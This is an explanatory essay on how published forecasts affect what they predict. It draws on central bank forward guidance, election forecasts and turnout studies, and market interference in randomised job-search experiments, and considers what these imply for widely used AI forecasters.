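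The same statement can be read as a forecast or a promise. In January 2012 the Federal Reserve (the Fed), the US central bank, announced that it expected to keep its interest rate exceptionally low until "late 2014". This was bad news as a forecast, because it implied nearly three more years of economic weakness. But if the Fed was promising to keep the rate low even if the economy recovered sooner, the announcement was good news and a reason to borrow and spend.

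Promises of this kind are hard to believe. Once the economy recovers, the promise has already had its effect, and the bank has good reason to raise the rate. If people expect it to do so, the promise has no effect. Charles Evans, one of the paper's authors and then a Fed official, proposed a rule that outsiders could check, under which the Fed would start raising its rate from zero once unemployment fell below 7% or expected inflation rose above 3%.

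### Why people give a public forecast extra weight

Morris and Shin's *Social Value of Public Information* (2002) showed that sensible people can rely on a public forecast more than its accuracy justifies. In the model, each person wants to choose an action that suits the true state of the economy and is close to other people's actions. Everyone sees the same public signal, and each person also has private information with its own independent error.

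The precision of a signal is 1 divided by the variance of its error. If the public signal has precision α, private information has precision β, and r (from 0 to 1) measures how much people care about matching each other, then:

weight on the public signal = α / (α + β(1 − r))

Private information gets the remaining weight. If r = 0, the weight on the public signal is α/(α + β), which produces the most accurate estimate. With α = β = 1, raising r from 0 to 0.5 increases that weight from 1/2 to 2/3.

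Suppose hotel owners in a resort are setting their prices for next summer. The tourist board's forecast implies a price of $160, while one owner's bookings imply $100. The two sources are equally accurate, so the owner's best estimate of the right price is $130. But the other owners have read the same forecast, and if they give it half the weight, the owner should expect them to charge about $145 on average. An owner who wants to be equally close to the right price and the others' average would therefore charge $137.50. If the other owners reason the same way, their expected average rises again, and the owner's best price rises to about $139.40. Repeating this reasoning converges to $140, which gives the forecast two-thirds of the weight.

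This extra weight makes the forecast's mistakes more damaging. The owners' private errors largely cancel out across the resort, but the tourist board's error carries through to the average price. If its forecast is $30 too high, the average price ends up $20 too high, compared with $15 without the extra weight.

In one version of the model, the only aim is to bring the average action close to the truth. With n people and equally precise signals, the ideal weight on the public signal is then 1/(n + 1), so a thousand hotel owners should almost ignore the forecast. This result assumes that their private errors are independent, but Morris and Shin expect real private information to share some errors.

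The result also depends on people wanting to act alike. In the model, people rely more on private information when they want to act differently from each other, as drivers do when they avoid a busy road. When people want to act alike, private information is less valuable to them, and they have less reason to acquire it.

### When a more accurate forecast does harm

Morris and Shin measure welfare by how close each person's action is to the truth. More precise public information lowers welfare when:

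α < β(2r − 1)(1 − r)

The table applies their formulas to people who care three times as much about matching others as about being right (r = 0.75).

| Precision of the public forecast, relative to private information | Most accurate weight on the forecast | Weight people give it | Average squared error (1 = no public forecast) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/16 | 6% | 20% | 1.28 |
| 1/8 | 11% | 33% | 1.33 |
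| 1/2 | 33% | 67% | 1.00 |
| 1 | 50% | 80% | 0.68 |
| 4 | 80% | 94% | 0.22 |

A very poor forecast does harm because people give it three times as much weight as it deserves. A forecast helps people only if it is more than half as precise as their private information.

Svensson (2006), in a comment also titled *Social Value of Public Information*, argued that Morris and Shin's model supports openness, although many readers had taken their paper as an argument for central banks to say less. The condition for harm cannot hold if r is 0.5 or less, so a better forecast always helps in the hotel example. Even at r = 0.75, the value most favourable to Morris and Shin's result, the condition holds only if the public forecast is less than one eighth as precise as private information, which would make its typical error nearly three times as large. Svensson considered this extremely unlikely for a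 central bank, which spends far more on economic analysis than any private investor.

Morris, Shin and Tong, in a reply with the same main title, *Social Value of Public Information*, accepted these conclusions but warned that the public forecast and people's private information may contain the same mistake, perhaps because both reflect a flawed conventional wisdom. In their example with two people and r = 0.5, a central bank can publish a forecast that shares some of this mistake or one that is independent of it but has twice the error variance. The average squared error is 0.39 with the more precise forecast and 0.35 with the less precise one. Svensson objected that a realistic central bank forecast would contain less of the shared mistake. On that assumption, the error with the more precise forecast falls to 0.20, making it clearly better.

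Shared mistakes seem a more serious concern for AI forecasters than low accuracy. The best systems forecast about as well as the best humans, so they are unlikely to fail Svensson's test with ordinary users. But language models seem to have learned some of their biases from human writing, and their users may already share them.

Svensson's reply has not settled the matter for central banks either. In *Optimal Policy Intervention and the Social Value of Public Information*, James and Lawler (2007) extended the model to cover the bank's direct actions as well as its announcements, and found that this considerably strengthened Morris and Shin's conclusions.

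### Learning from prices that the forecaster has moved

Central banks study bond prices to learn what investors know about the economy, but investors set those prices partly by guessing what the central bank will do. Morris and Shin (2018) call this the reflection problem in *Central Bank Forward Guidance and the Signal Value of Market Prices*. The economist Paul Samuelson had compared the central bank to a monkey that sees a mirror for the first time and reacts to its own image.

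In the model, a central bank sets its rate based partly on the market's average view and partly on its own survey. Investors have private information about the economy, and they all know the prevailing market story. In the worked example, private information is twice as precise as the story, but investors care only about guessing the bank's decision.

If the bank ignores the market, investors give their private information two-thirds of the weight. If the bank gives the market's view a weight of 0.63, the weight on private information falls to 0.42. If the bank follows the market entirely, that weight falls to zero, and prices contain only the story. So the more the bank relies on the market, the less it learns from it. A weight of 0.63 is the best choice for a bank that can commit to a rule in advance. Without a commitment, the bank gives the market's view a weight of 0.71 and learns even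 less from prices.

Inflation swaps may be a real example. These contracts let pension funds and others insure against inflation, so their price is a common measure of expected inflation. After 2014, the swap price began to move in step with ordinary bond yields. Morris and Shin suggest that investors expected central banks to ease policy whenever the swap price fell, and bought bonds as soon as it did. If so, a central bank that treated the price as independent evidence about inflation would have been partly seeing investors' expectations of its own response.

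An AI forecaster that uses prediction market prices can have the same problem. Suppose a model's own analysis gives an event a probability of 80%, while traders would price it at 50% without seeing the model's forecast. After reading the forecast, the traders move 40% of the way towards it, so the price rises to 62%. If the model then averages its analysis with the price, it reports 71%, whereas averaging with the traders' independent view would have given 65%. Recovering the original 50% would require knowing how far the traders had moved towards the forecast.

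More guidance can leave investors less certain. Ehrmann, Gaballo and colleagues, in *Can More Public Information Raise Uncertainty?*, compared several countries and found that forward guidance generally made government bond yields react less to economic news, but guidance tied to a date in the near future made them react more. The researchers argue that precise information about future rates makes market prices less informative, and that this loss can outweigh the benefit of the information itself.

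### How much statements move interest rates

On 28 January 2004 the Fed left its rate unchanged, as investors had fully expected. But in its statement, it replaced the assurance that it could keep policy loose for "a considerable period" with one that it could be "patient" about tightening. Within half an hour, two-year government bond yields rose by 0.20 percentage points and five-year yields by 0.25. In *Do Actions Speak Louder Than Words?*, Gürkaynak, Sack and Swanson (2005) describe these as the largest movements around any Fed announcement in 14 years of data.

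They used half-hour windows because other economic news rarely arrives in such a short time. They then separated surprises about the current rate from surprises about its future path. Nine of the ten largest path surprises came with a written statement. Ten-year yields rose by 0.13 percentage points when a surprise about the current rate raised the rate expected a year ahead by 0.55 points, and by 0.28 points when a path surprise raised it by the same amount.

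Path surprises accounted for about three quarters of the explainable movement in five-year yields and nine tenths of that in ten-year yields. Investors react to a statement because they expect the Fed to act on it later, so the action affects yields before the Fed takes it. These shares therefore don't mean that the Fed's words matter more than its actions.

### Do announcements change private forecasts?

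Nakamura and Steinsson (2013), in *High Frequency Identification of Monetary Non-Neutrality*, found that professional forecasters raised their growth forecasts after the Fed unexpectedly raised its rate, although economists would normally predict slower growth. Campbell and colleagues had found a similar pattern for unemployment. One explanation is that forecasters take the increase as a sign that the Fed knows the economy is stronger than they thought. In Nakamura and Steinsson's model, these changes in belief about the economy account for about two-thirds of the response of inflation-adjusted interest rates. *Forward Guidance and Macroeconomic Outcomes Since the Financial Crisis* (Campbell, Fisher and colleagues, 2016) later attributed the puzzling forecast revisions almost entirely to Delphic guidance.

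Even if this is right, the revisions overstate how much the Fed's information changes the economy because, as Nakamura and Steinsson point out, much of that information would have become public anyway. The announcement's effect through this channel is limited to what people do differently because they learned the news sooner.

Bauer and Swanson (2023), in *An Alternative Explanation for the "Fed Information Effect"*, think that forecasters were mostly reacting to the same economic news as the Fed, not learning from the Fed. The forecasts came from a monthly survey, so a revision could reflect anything that had happened during the month. A strong jobs report, for example, could lead forecasters to expect more growth and also lead the Fed to raise its rate. The increase would still surprise investors if they had underestimated how strongly the Fed would respond. Spiro's study of Metaculus forecasts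 had a similar problem.

When Bauer and Swanson accounted for economic news, the puzzle disappeared. A surprise increase of one percentage point in the Fed's rate was associated with growth forecasts about 0.25 to 0.6 points lower. They also asked the 52 forecasting teams in the survey how they respond to Fed announcements, and 36 replied. After a surprise rate increase, 18 would lower their growth forecasts, 13 would not change them, five said it depended on other factors, and none would routinely raise them.

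The Fed also publishes its own forecasts of growth, unemployment and inflation. Of the 34 teams that answered a question about these, 24 said they did not revise their growth forecasts in response. This may be reasonable, because the Fed's internal forecasts had been about as accurate as the survey average. The teams sell forecasts and may underestimate how much they learn from a rival, so their answers do not rule out a small effect. But the answers suggest that experts with good information of their own will not automatically defer to a famous forecaster.

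### Published rate paths and the Fed's change of course

Some central banks publish a numerical forecast of their own interest rate. New Zealand's began in 1997, Norway's in 2005 and Sweden's in 2007. Investors do not always believe these forecasts, even though the bank sets the rate. In September 2011 Sweden's central bank forecast that its rate would rise over the next few years, while investors expected much lower rates. The investors were right, and by the end of 2014 the rate was zero.

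Every quarter the Fed publishes a "dot plot", in which each dot shows one official's view of the appropriate interest rate. In June 2026 its new chair, Kevin Warsh, declined to submit a dot and began a review of the Fed's communications, as Saphir (2026) reported in *Fed chief Warsh skips rate-path ‘dot,’ launches communications review*. The Fed also removed forward guidance from its policy statement. In *Fed Scraps Forward Guidance Under Chair Kevin Warsh*, Daly (2026) expected this to make financial planning harder for companies. Officials unanimously supported the shorter statement, according to The Business Times' *Kevin Warsh kicks off US Fed chief tenure with sweeping review* (2026). They still published projections, which showed inflation slowing sharply in 2027.

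By September, Hoffman (2026) was arguing in *The Fed's forecasts keep missing, so it may stop making them* that Warsh was probably right to consider the dot plot more trouble than it was worth. Frequent misses are a weaker reason to stop publishing it than they may seem, because in Morris and Shin's original model, a forecast that often misses is still useful unless it is much worse than what investors could work out for themselves. The case for stopping is stronger if investors treat the dots as promises, or if the Fed relies on market prices that mostly reflect its own projections.

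### Where the comparison with AI fails

Unlike an AI forecaster, a central bank sets the interest rate it forecasts. Investors who read the Fed's statement in January 2004 learned what the people who would set the rate intended. An AI forecast of the same rate could be just as accurate without giving them that information, so the movements in bond yields probably overstate the effect an equally trusted outsider could have. The Fed's forecasts of economic growth are a closer comparison, because the Fed influences growth but cannot set it. The evidence that other forecasters follow the Fed's growth forecasts is much weaker.

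Central banks also speak in public, so investors know that everyone else has heard the same statement. People who ask a chatbot for a forecast may not realise that many others have received the same answer. In the hotel example, owners who each thought the $160 forecast was private would have no reason to give it extra weight, so they would give it half the weight instead of two-thirds. But they would all still be using the same forecast, so a $30 error in it would raise the average price by $15.

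The Fed has eight scheduled policy meetings a year, and its officials have to defend their decisions before Congress. Outsiders can compare each statement with the last and measure the market's reaction to the minute. An AI model answers differently worded questions all day, and usually only the user and the company can see the answers. If the model made a mistake that affected many users, outsiders would have no single statement to check and no obvious time to look for its effect.

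## Do published election forecasts change turnout and votes?

Unlike a central bank, an election forecaster has no control over the outcome, so a forecast can affect the result only through people who react to it. Studies have found that polls and forecasts can change turnout, sometimes by several percentage points. It is less clear that they change who wins, because lower turnout changes the winner only if one side loses more votes than the other.

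### How a forecast could change the result

A forecast that candidate A will probably beat candidate B can affect voters in several ways. Some may switch to A, or become keener to vote because they support the likely winner (a bandwagon effect). Others may rally to B (an underdog effect). Supporters of both candidates may stay at home because the result looks settled. If a third candidate, C, has no chance, C's supporters may vote tactically for whichever of A and B they dislike less.

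Suppose 2 million people are eligible to vote. Without a forecast, A would get 603,000 votes, B 597,000 and C 100,000, so A would win by about half a percentage point. Any one of these reactions would be enough to elect B:

| Reaction to the forecast | People needed | Share of the group |
|---|---|---|
| A's voters stay at home | 6,001 | 1.0% of A's voters |
| A's voters switch to B | 3,001 | 0.5% of A's voters |
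| Non-voters turn out for B | 6,001 | 0.9% of non-voters |
| C's voters switch to B | 6,001 | 6.0% of C's voters |

An ordinary survey could not detect a change of even 6,001 people, which is only 0.3% of the electorate. But if the forecast keeps 1% of A's voters and 1% of B's voters at home, 12,000 fewer people vote and A still wins by 5,940 votes.

Herbert Simon noted in 1954 that when more than one forecast would come true if published, the choice of which to publish can decide the winner. *Real-Life Examples of Prediction Systems Interfering with the Real World* quotes the passage. Suppose A would get 49% against a single opponent if nobody published a forecast, and a forecast of a clear lead adds 3 points to the leader's share. Forecasting 46% for A would then lower A's share to 46%, and forecasting 52% would raise it to 52%. Both forecasts would be correct, but A would win only if the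 second were published. Simon showed that there is always at least one correct forecast that leaves the winner the same as if no forecast had been published.

### When voters already know the result

The largest effect on turnout occurred when the forecast was almost certain. Until a 2005 reform, French territories west of the mainland, such as Martinique and French Polynesia, did some or all of their voting after the mainland had finished. At 8 pm in Paris, television channels announced estimates that were usually within 0.3 points of each candidate's final share. The western territories have only about 1.5% of France's voters, so they could almost never change the result. Since the reform, they have voted on Saturday, a day before the mainland.

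*Exit Polls, Turnout, and Bandwagon Voting* (Morton, Muller and colleagues, 2015) compared France's western overseas territories, which knew the mainland result when they voted in 2002 but not in 2007, with its eastern territories, which had always voted without knowing it. Between the presidential elections of those two years, average turnout rose from 46% to 65% in the west and from 55% to 64% in the east. The main estimate is that knowing the result lowered turnout by about 11 percentage points. Other versions of the analysis, some using every presidential election from 1981 to 2012, gave reductions of 6 to 18 points.

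Turnout in parliamentary elections, where each territory chooses its own representatives, did not change significantly after the reform. This makes it less likely that something else made people in the west keener to vote, although the estimate was imprecise.

Exit polls had a smaller effect in the second round of France's 2017 presidential election, when Belgian and Swiss media published them before voting ended. *Exit polls and voter turnout in the 2017 French elections* estimates that turnout fell by 3 to 4 points after publication. Many people had already voted by then, and others probably did not see the polls. In 1980, US television networks called the presidential election while people on the West Coast could still vote. Morton and colleagues report that studies of that region gave mixed results.

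### How people react to a probability of winning

Most election forecasts leave more doubt than an exit poll, but many make the race look less close by reporting a candidate's probability of winning. A candidate whom polls put at 55% of the vote may have an 87% chance of winning. In *Projecting Confidence*, Westwood, Messing and Lelkes (2020) presented both kinds of figure to 4,151 Americans in a survey about an imaginary Senate race. People who saw the 55% vote share expected the candidate to get 56.5% of the vote, while those who saw the equivalent 87% probability expected 64.6%.

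Some people confused the probability of winning with the expected vote share. Among those who saw only a probability, 8.6% gave almost that same number when estimating the candidate's vote share, compared with 2.1% of those who saw both numbers. A forecaster, human or AI, could therefore prevent much of this confusion by always giving the vote share too.

About 93% of participants said they would vote, whichever numbers they had seen. Participants gave up nothing by saying so, so Westwood and colleagues also ran a game in which voting cost money. They gave 1,171 people $15 each and assigned them to teams for five rounds. A player could pay $1 to vote, which raised the team's chance of winning. Each member of the winning team gained $2, and each member of the losing team lost $2. Winning instead of losing was therefore worth $4, so a player who cared only about money would vote only if the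 chance of casting the deciding vote was above 25%.

Before each decision about whether to vote, players saw their team's expected vote share and its probability of winning. Moving the probability 20 points away from 50% reduced voting by 3.4 percentage points, and moving it 40 points away reduced voting by 6.9. The expected vote share had no detectable effect.

The game probably exaggerates the effect on a real election. In a standard model of turnout, a person votes if:

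P × B + D > C

P is the perceived chance of casting the deciding vote, B is the benefit if the preferred candidate wins, D is the sense of duty and C is the cost of voting. A forecast mainly affects P. Players on an arbitrary team have little reason to feel a duty to vote, so P matters more to them than to citizens who would vote even in a hopeless race. The players also saw the forecast immediately before deciding, while many citizens may never see one.

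### Did forecasts affect the 2016 US election?

Westwood and colleagues suggest that forecasts giving Hillary Clinton a 70% to 99% chance of winning in 2016 may have helped Donald Trump beat her. In the game, however, a one-sided forecast discouraged the weaker team about as much as the stronger one. The argument therefore holds only if Democrats saw or believed the forecasts more than Republicans did.

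Some evidence suggests that published forecasts affect turnout. The websites that published probabilities had left-leaning audiences, and cable channels with more liberal viewers mentioned the probabilities more often. More than 30% of Democrats in a national survey expected one candidate to "win by quite a bit", a larger share than in other recent elections. In surveys going back to 1952, people who expected such a clear win were about 2.5% less likely to vote.

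In 2016, a slightly larger fall in turnout among Clinton's supporters than among Trump's would have been enough to change the result. Clinton lost Wisconsin by 0.8 points, Pennsylvania by 0.7 and Michigan by 0.2. If two parties have equal support and 60% of each side normally votes, a one-point fall in turnout on one side alone reduces its margin by about 0.8 points. But none of this shows that forecasts caused such a fall. *Real-Life Examples* calls the idea plausible and notes that the Democratic vote rose from 66 million in 2016 to 81 million in 2020. The Republican vote also rose, from 63 million to 74 million, so the comparison is weak evidence about the effect of forecasts.

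Forecasts can also affect an election through a few powerful readers. James Comey, then director of the FBI, told Congress days before the 2016 election that he had reopened an investigation into Hillary Clinton's emails. He later acknowledged that expecting Clinton to win had been a factor in his decision to tell Congress.

It is also hard to tell whether an election forecaster deserves this much trust. According to a paper by Grimmer, Knox and Westwood, quoted in *Why are we making probabilistic election forecasts?* (2024), presidential elections are too rare to provide enough data to judge forecasters' accuracy. Voters may therefore react to a 90% forecast long before anyone can tell whether 70% would have been more reasonable.

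### Close polls in Switzerland

Swiss referendums provide better evidence about votes that are still undecided. Switzerland's public television station has sponsored national polls before referendums since 1998, and the last poll usually appears 11 days before voting ends. Most people in Geneva vote by post, and the canton records how many ballots arrive each day. Bursztyn, Cantoni and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying the Effect of Election Closeness on Voter Turnout*, used these records to track voting after polls for 52 referendums.

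When a poll was one standard deviation closer than average, turnout rose by an extra 0.4 percentage points on each of the next three days. Cumulative turnout was still higher on the final day, so the increase was not just people voting earlier. Campaigns also bought more newspaper advertising after close polls, but this began after three days, too late to explain the initial rise in turnout. Elsewhere in Switzerland, close polls raised turnout more where local newspapers gave them more coverage.

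The extra voters tended to support the side that was behind. Bursztyn and colleagues compared 2,176 municipalities, using earlier election results to estimate support for each side. If support for the trailing side is 20 points higher in one municipality than in another, the estimates imply that a poll one standard deviation closer raises turnout by 0.25 points more in the first municipality than in the second, and the trailing side's vote share by 1.3 points more.

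Effects of this size could change the result of a close referendum. In a simulation where no poll was closer than the average split of 61% to 39%, three referendums, two on immigration and one on pensions, had the opposite result. In another simulation, where every poll was one standard deviation closer, four other results changed. These reversals are less certain than the rise in turnout because they depend on inferring voters' loyalties from how their municipality had voted before.

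### Do forecasts help the leader or the underdog?

Other studies have found bandwagon effects. Morton and colleagues found that France's western overseas territories voted more like the mainland when they knew its result, before a reform moved their vote earlier. Their data cannot show whether people switched to the winner or whether the loser's supporters stayed at home. The comparison is also weak because it includes only four rounds of voting after the reform.

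Morton and colleagues also describe Meredith and Malhotra's study of California's 2008 presidential primary. Barack Obama, the front-runner by then, did worse in districts where everyone had to vote by post. Bursztyn and colleagues cite a laboratory experiment and a field experiment in South Africa that also point to a bandwagon effect.

These results may be compatible with the Swiss ones. People have a reason to vote if they learn that their side is slightly behind, but not if they learn that it has already lost. The direction of the effect may therefore depend on the size of the predicted lead, the country and the type of vote. Nobody could safely assume that a widely used AI forecaster would help the candidate it predicted to win.

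### Why some field experiments find no effect

Gerber, Hoffman and colleagues (2020), in *One in a Million*, showed US voters polls with either a close race or a clear lead. Their beliefs moved in the expected direction, but the voters' turnout did not change. A much larger experiment during the 2014 elections for state governors also found little relationship between poll information and turnout.

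The polls may not have changed beliefs enough. Participants overestimated the chance of a very close election even after seeing them, and Gerber and colleagues caution that the strength of their evidence depends on how much the polls changed beliefs. Bursztyn and colleagues add that both groups in such an experiment keep hearing about the race from other sources. The two groups may therefore hold similar beliefs by election day.

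A national poll also differs from a private message because friends, colleagues and journalists all hear about it. One vote is very unlikely to decide a Swiss referendum, so Bursztyn and colleagues think people may be reacting partly to the conversations they expect to have about the referendum afterwards. A message to one voter would not have that effect.

How researchers deliver the message also matters. Westwood and colleagues report that earlier messages about close races raised turnout among people reached by telephone, while postcards, which people may not have read, had no effect. *Messages Designed to Increase Perceived Electoral Closeness Increase Turnout* (Biggers, Hendry and Huber, 2024) tested telephone messages in seven US states. Telling people that a type of contest was decided by few votes raised turnout more than telling them it was decided by many or giving them an ordinary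 reminder to vote.

The experiments by Gerber and colleagues are good evidence that one extra poll has little effect on a voter who already hears a lot about the race. They are much weaker evidence about what would happen if the forecast changed everywhere at once, as it could if most voters used the same AI system.

### Prediction-market odds in the news

Traders on Polymarket and Kalshi had bet more than $220 million on the 2026 congressional elections by the end of September, compared with $92 million in the whole 2024 cycle, according to KSL's *Inside the booming market for US midterm election bets*. Sataua (2026) reported in *Most Americans oppose election betting* that television networks were also adding the odds to their election coverage. Betting totals do not measure how many people saw the odds or changed their vote because of them.

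KSL also reports that the top 1% of traders account for most of the money bet. If those traders make a mistake, television can spread it to millions of people who have never placed a bet. Misleading information can also move the odds. In 2017, a poll of doubtful origin showed the musician Kid Rock leading Senator Debbie Stabenow in Michigan. *Real-Life Examples* reports that the price of a bet on Stabenow fell from 78 cents to as low as 63 the next day, before recovering to 70.

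Forecasts and markets may influence each other too. On election night in 2018, the forecasting site FiveThirtyEight misread partial vote counts and briefly gave Republicans a 60% chance of keeping the House of Representatives. Westwood and colleagues note that Republican odds on the betting site PredictIt then rose above 50%, and US government bond yields rose by 0.02 to 0.04 percentage points. Traders may have copied the forecast or misread the same vote counts themselves.

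Odds near 50% should do little to discourage voters. On 1 September 2026, Polymarket's *2026 Midterm Elections predictions & odds* gave Democrats a 53% chance of winning the Senate. If the voting game's results applied to such odds, a move from 50% to 53% would lower turnout by only about half a percentage point. A 90% forecast would be more concerning, especially if it were overconfident.

### Election forecasts from chatbots

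Chatbot providers were cautious during the 2024 elections. Google restricted which election questions its Gemini chatbot would answer and referred people to its search engine. OpenAI reported that on US election day and the day after, ChatGPT gave about two million answers directing people who asked for results to news organisations such as the Associated Press and Reuters. Many people were therefore already using a chatbot to follow the election, although questions about results asked after voting ended could not affect turnout. Voters referred to news pages will still see forecasts if those pages display polls and betting odds.

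A chatbot that argues for a candidate can also change votes, even if voters learn nothing about who is likely to win. Experiments on chatbots' arguments therefore cannot measure the effect of their forecasts. To measure that, researchers would need to vary the forecast while keeping the information about the candidates the same.

### Limits on publishing polls

Many governments consider the risk serious enough to restrict publication. Morton and colleagues cite a 2003 survey of 66 countries in which 59 allowed exit polls, but 41 of those banned publishing the results before voting ended. Bursztyn and colleagues report that Italy bans publishing polls in the last 15 days before a vote and Switzerland in the last 10, while the United States and Australia have no such ban.

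The French government said it introduced its reform for the western territories because early results were likely to increase abstention and might influence how people voted. Morton and colleagues later found strong evidence of the first effect and weaker evidence of the second. Laws against publishing early results are difficult to enforce across borders. In 2017, French media could not legally publish exit polls during voting, but French voters could read them on Belgian and Swiss websites.

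## Why do experiments on individual users miss market-wide effects?

The experiments that sent polls to individual voters were randomised tests, the standard way to measure how information affects people. Researchers choose at random who receives the information (the treated group) and who does not (the control group), then compare average outcomes. The groups otherwise differ only by chance, so any difference in outcomes should come from the information. Technology companies call these A/B tests and run them constantly.

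The comparison gives the effect of informing everybody only if treating one person leaves other people's outcomes unchanged. Statisticians call this the stable unit treatment value assumption, and they call violations of it interference. People who compete for the same jobs or trade at the same price interfere with each other almost by definition, so a test on them can find a large effect where there is none, or miss a large one.

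### Two tests with misleading results

Suppose 100 people are looking for work in a town with 50 vacancies, and employers will fill all of them. Without a forecast, half the job seekers find work. A researcher gives ten of them a forecast of which employers are about to hire. They apply early, and eight of the ten (80%) get jobs. The other 90 compete for the remaining 42 jobs, so about 47% of them succeed. The researcher measures a gain of 33 percentage points. But if all 100 people receive the forecast, they still compete for 50 jobs, and half of them find work, as before.

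The forecast did help the ten people who had it, raising their chances from 50% to 80%. They gained three jobs between them, which the other 90 people lost. Of the 33-point gap between the two groups, 30 points are a gain that would disappear if everyone had the forecast. The other 3 points or so are harm to the control group, and this harm makes the forecast look better.

Suppose 10,000 people trade a share that costs $100, and half of them receive a forecast that the company will do well. Their extra orders push the price up to $101. A researcher who compares the prices the two groups pay finds no difference, because everyone pays $101. If the price rises in proportion to the extra orders, giving everyone the forecast would raise it to $102.

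Let T(s) be the average outcome of people who have the forecast when a share s of the population has it, and C(s) the average outcome of those who do not. Then:

difference between groups = T(s) − C(s)

global treatment effect = T(1) − C(0)

The global treatment effect compares a world where everyone has the forecast with one where nobody does. *Treatment Effects in Market Equilibrium* (Munro, Wager and Xu, 2021) treats it as the meaningful quantity for policy decisions when people affect each other.

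| | Nobody has the forecast, C(0) | Control group in the test, C(s) | Treated group in the test, T(s) | Everyone has the forecast, T(1) | Difference between groups | Global treatment effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of finding a job | 50% | 47% | 80% | 50% | 33 points | 0 |
| Price paid for the share | $100 | $101 | $101 | $102 | 0 | $2 |

A larger sample does not solve the problem. With 100,000 job seekers and 50,000 vacancies, the test would give the same 33 points with a smaller margin of error. The test is a good measure of how much one person gains from the forecast while few others have it. The effect on everyone can even have the opposite sign, as when too many drivers follow the same route advice.

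Such errors can be large. *The Price of Isolation* (2026) cites research on online marketplaces where interference through shared budgets biased estimates by up to 230% of the effect's size.

### Job-search experiments in France and Denmark

Economists have measured interference between job seekers by randomising twice. They randomly set the share of people in each area who get help, then randomly choose who those people are. Comparing untreated people in areas with and without the programme shows whether helping some job seekers harmed the others.

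In *Do Labor Market Policies Have Displacement Effects?*, Crépon, Duflo and colleagues (2012) varied the share of job seekers who could be offered help across 235 French labour markets. The programme paid private agencies to help graduates under 30 who had been looking for work for at least six months. Depending on the area, the agencies could offer help to 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of those eligible.

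Eight months later, among people who had no job at the start, those offered help were 2.5 percentage points more likely to have a long-term job than others in the same areas. An ordinary test would have measured only this difference. But the people not offered help were 2.1 points less likely to have such a job than job seekers in areas without the programme. Compared with job seekers in those areas, an offer of help therefore raised the chance of a long-term job by only about 0.4 points, which was not statistically significant.

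Only some people offered the programme took part, so Crépon and colleagues also estimated the effect per participant. For every 1,000 participants, the comparison within areas implied 57 extra long-term jobs. Allowing for displacement reduced this to 36, while about 48 other people in the same areas missed out on a job. The net loss of 12 jobs is well within the margin of error, so the safest reading is that the programme created few jobs or none. The participants' advantage had also disappeared after a year.

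The evidence of displacement is weaker for the full sample than these totals suggest. The 2.1-point loss was significant only at the 10% level, and it appeared among men but not women, a difference the researchers could not fully explain. The loss was much larger in the weakest job markets, at 7.7 points, as one would expect when job seekers compete for few vacancies.

The harm also did not clearly increase with the share of graduates offered help. Eligible graduates made up only 19% of young job seekers on average, so offering help to 75% of them instead of 25% raised the share of all young job seekers offered help by less than ten points. Many of those who lost jobs to participants may also have been outside the study.

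A Danish experiment is closer to the case of an AI forecaster because it gave people information through a website. Altmann, Glenny and colleagues (2023), in *The Direct and Indirect Effects of Online Job Search Advice*, studied all 92,098 people receiving unemployment benefits in Denmark on one day in March 2019. The official job site showed some of them the number of vacancies in their chosen occupations, some a list of other occupations that might suit them, and some both. The site gave this advice to nobody in ten municipalities, to 60% of job seekers in 44 others, and to 90% in the remaining 44.

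Comparing everyone who received the advice with everyone who didn't suggested that it did little. After a year, vacancy information had raised earnings by 1.9%, and the other two versions had no significant effect. But the results varied widely with the share of people nearby who had received advice. Vacancy information and occupational recommendations each raised hours and earnings by 8.5% to 9.5% where fewer than half had received it, but these gains disappeared where more than three quarters had.

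People with similar profiles had received similar advice, so they applied for the same kinds of job. Job seekers who received no advice did not lose out and may have gained slightly, perhaps because they faced less competition in the occupations that advised job seekers had left. In Denmark, then, the people who received advice mainly harmed each other, whereas in France the harm fell on people who received no help.

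The Danish estimates also give an approximate global treatment effect. Added together, they imply that treated people in the areas with the most advice earned only about 1% more than untreated people in the areas with the least. The large gain at low exposure is less certain than the study's size suggests, because every municipality except the ten without advice had a treated share of at least 60%. Treated people could therefore have low exposure only if they lived next to one of those ten. However, a check using job seekers from the year before found no sign that outcomes already differed between areas with different exposure.

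### Trials of algorithmic recommendations

Later experiments have found less displacement. *How can AI improve search and matching?* (Le Barbanchon, Hensvik and Rathelot, 2023) tested a machine-learning system in Sweden that recommended individual vacancies based on a user's previous clicks. The experiment randomised 1.9 million users and 605,000 vacancies, and left some local job markets out entirely. Employment was 0.65% higher among users who saw recommendations.

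Some crowding occurred at recommended vacancies. Untreated users were 1.5% less likely to end up in those jobs than in comparable unrecommended jobs, although they applied to both equally often. But this had little effect on the overall result, and employers with no recommended vacancies did about as well as employers in the markets left out.

The Swedish results probably differed from Denmark's partly because the Swedish system gave different people different vacancies, instead of directing everyone with a similar profile to the same few occupations. The recommendations increased users' clicks on recommended vacancies by 44%, but their total clicks by only 0.4%. Recommendations had larger effects on who got a job when the vacancy was less popular, which suggests that a system can do more good by pointing people towards openings that others have overlooked.

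Behaghel, Dromundo and colleagues (2024), in *The Potential of Recommender Systems for Directing Job Search*, tried to prevent crowding. They emailed about 500,000 French job seekers links to firms that were likely to hire, and used a model to spread the recommendations over 40,000 firms. The job seekers who were emailed found short-term jobs at a rate 1% higher than a control group of about 300,000. Only about 7% of them applied to a recommended firm, around one percentage point more than would have applied anyway. There were too few extra applications to measure precisely how much crowding the design had avoided. Because the 1% is a difference between the two groups, it could also include some jobs that the control group would otherwise have had.

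Recommendations can also go to employers. *The effects of algorithmic labor market recommendations* reports an experiment in an online job market where recommending workers to employers led them to fill 20% more technical vacancies, with no evidence that other candidates lost out. The recommendations helped most with jobs that were likely to attract few applicants. These results are compatible with the Danish ones because displacement depends on how many people follow the advice, how similar their advice is, and whether there are unfilled jobs for them to take.

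### Randomising whole markets

If people affect each other only within a town, researchers can run a cluster experiment, which treats everyone in some towns and nobody in others. In the earlier job example, half the people in each kind of town would find work, so researchers would correctly estimate an effect of zero.

The design assumes that towns do not affect each other. Crépon and colleagues thought this reasonable because only 17% of eligible young people who found a job had to move for it. Any movement between areas would have made displacement look smaller than it was. Altmann and colleagues also counted treated people in neighbouring municipalities to account for this.

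Precision depends mainly on the number of markets. People in one town are affected by the same factory closures and good years, so adding more people from that town soon stops helping, for the same reason that adding correlated forecasters soon stops helping. Munro and colleagues point out that in a highly connected market there may be no good way to divide people into clusters.

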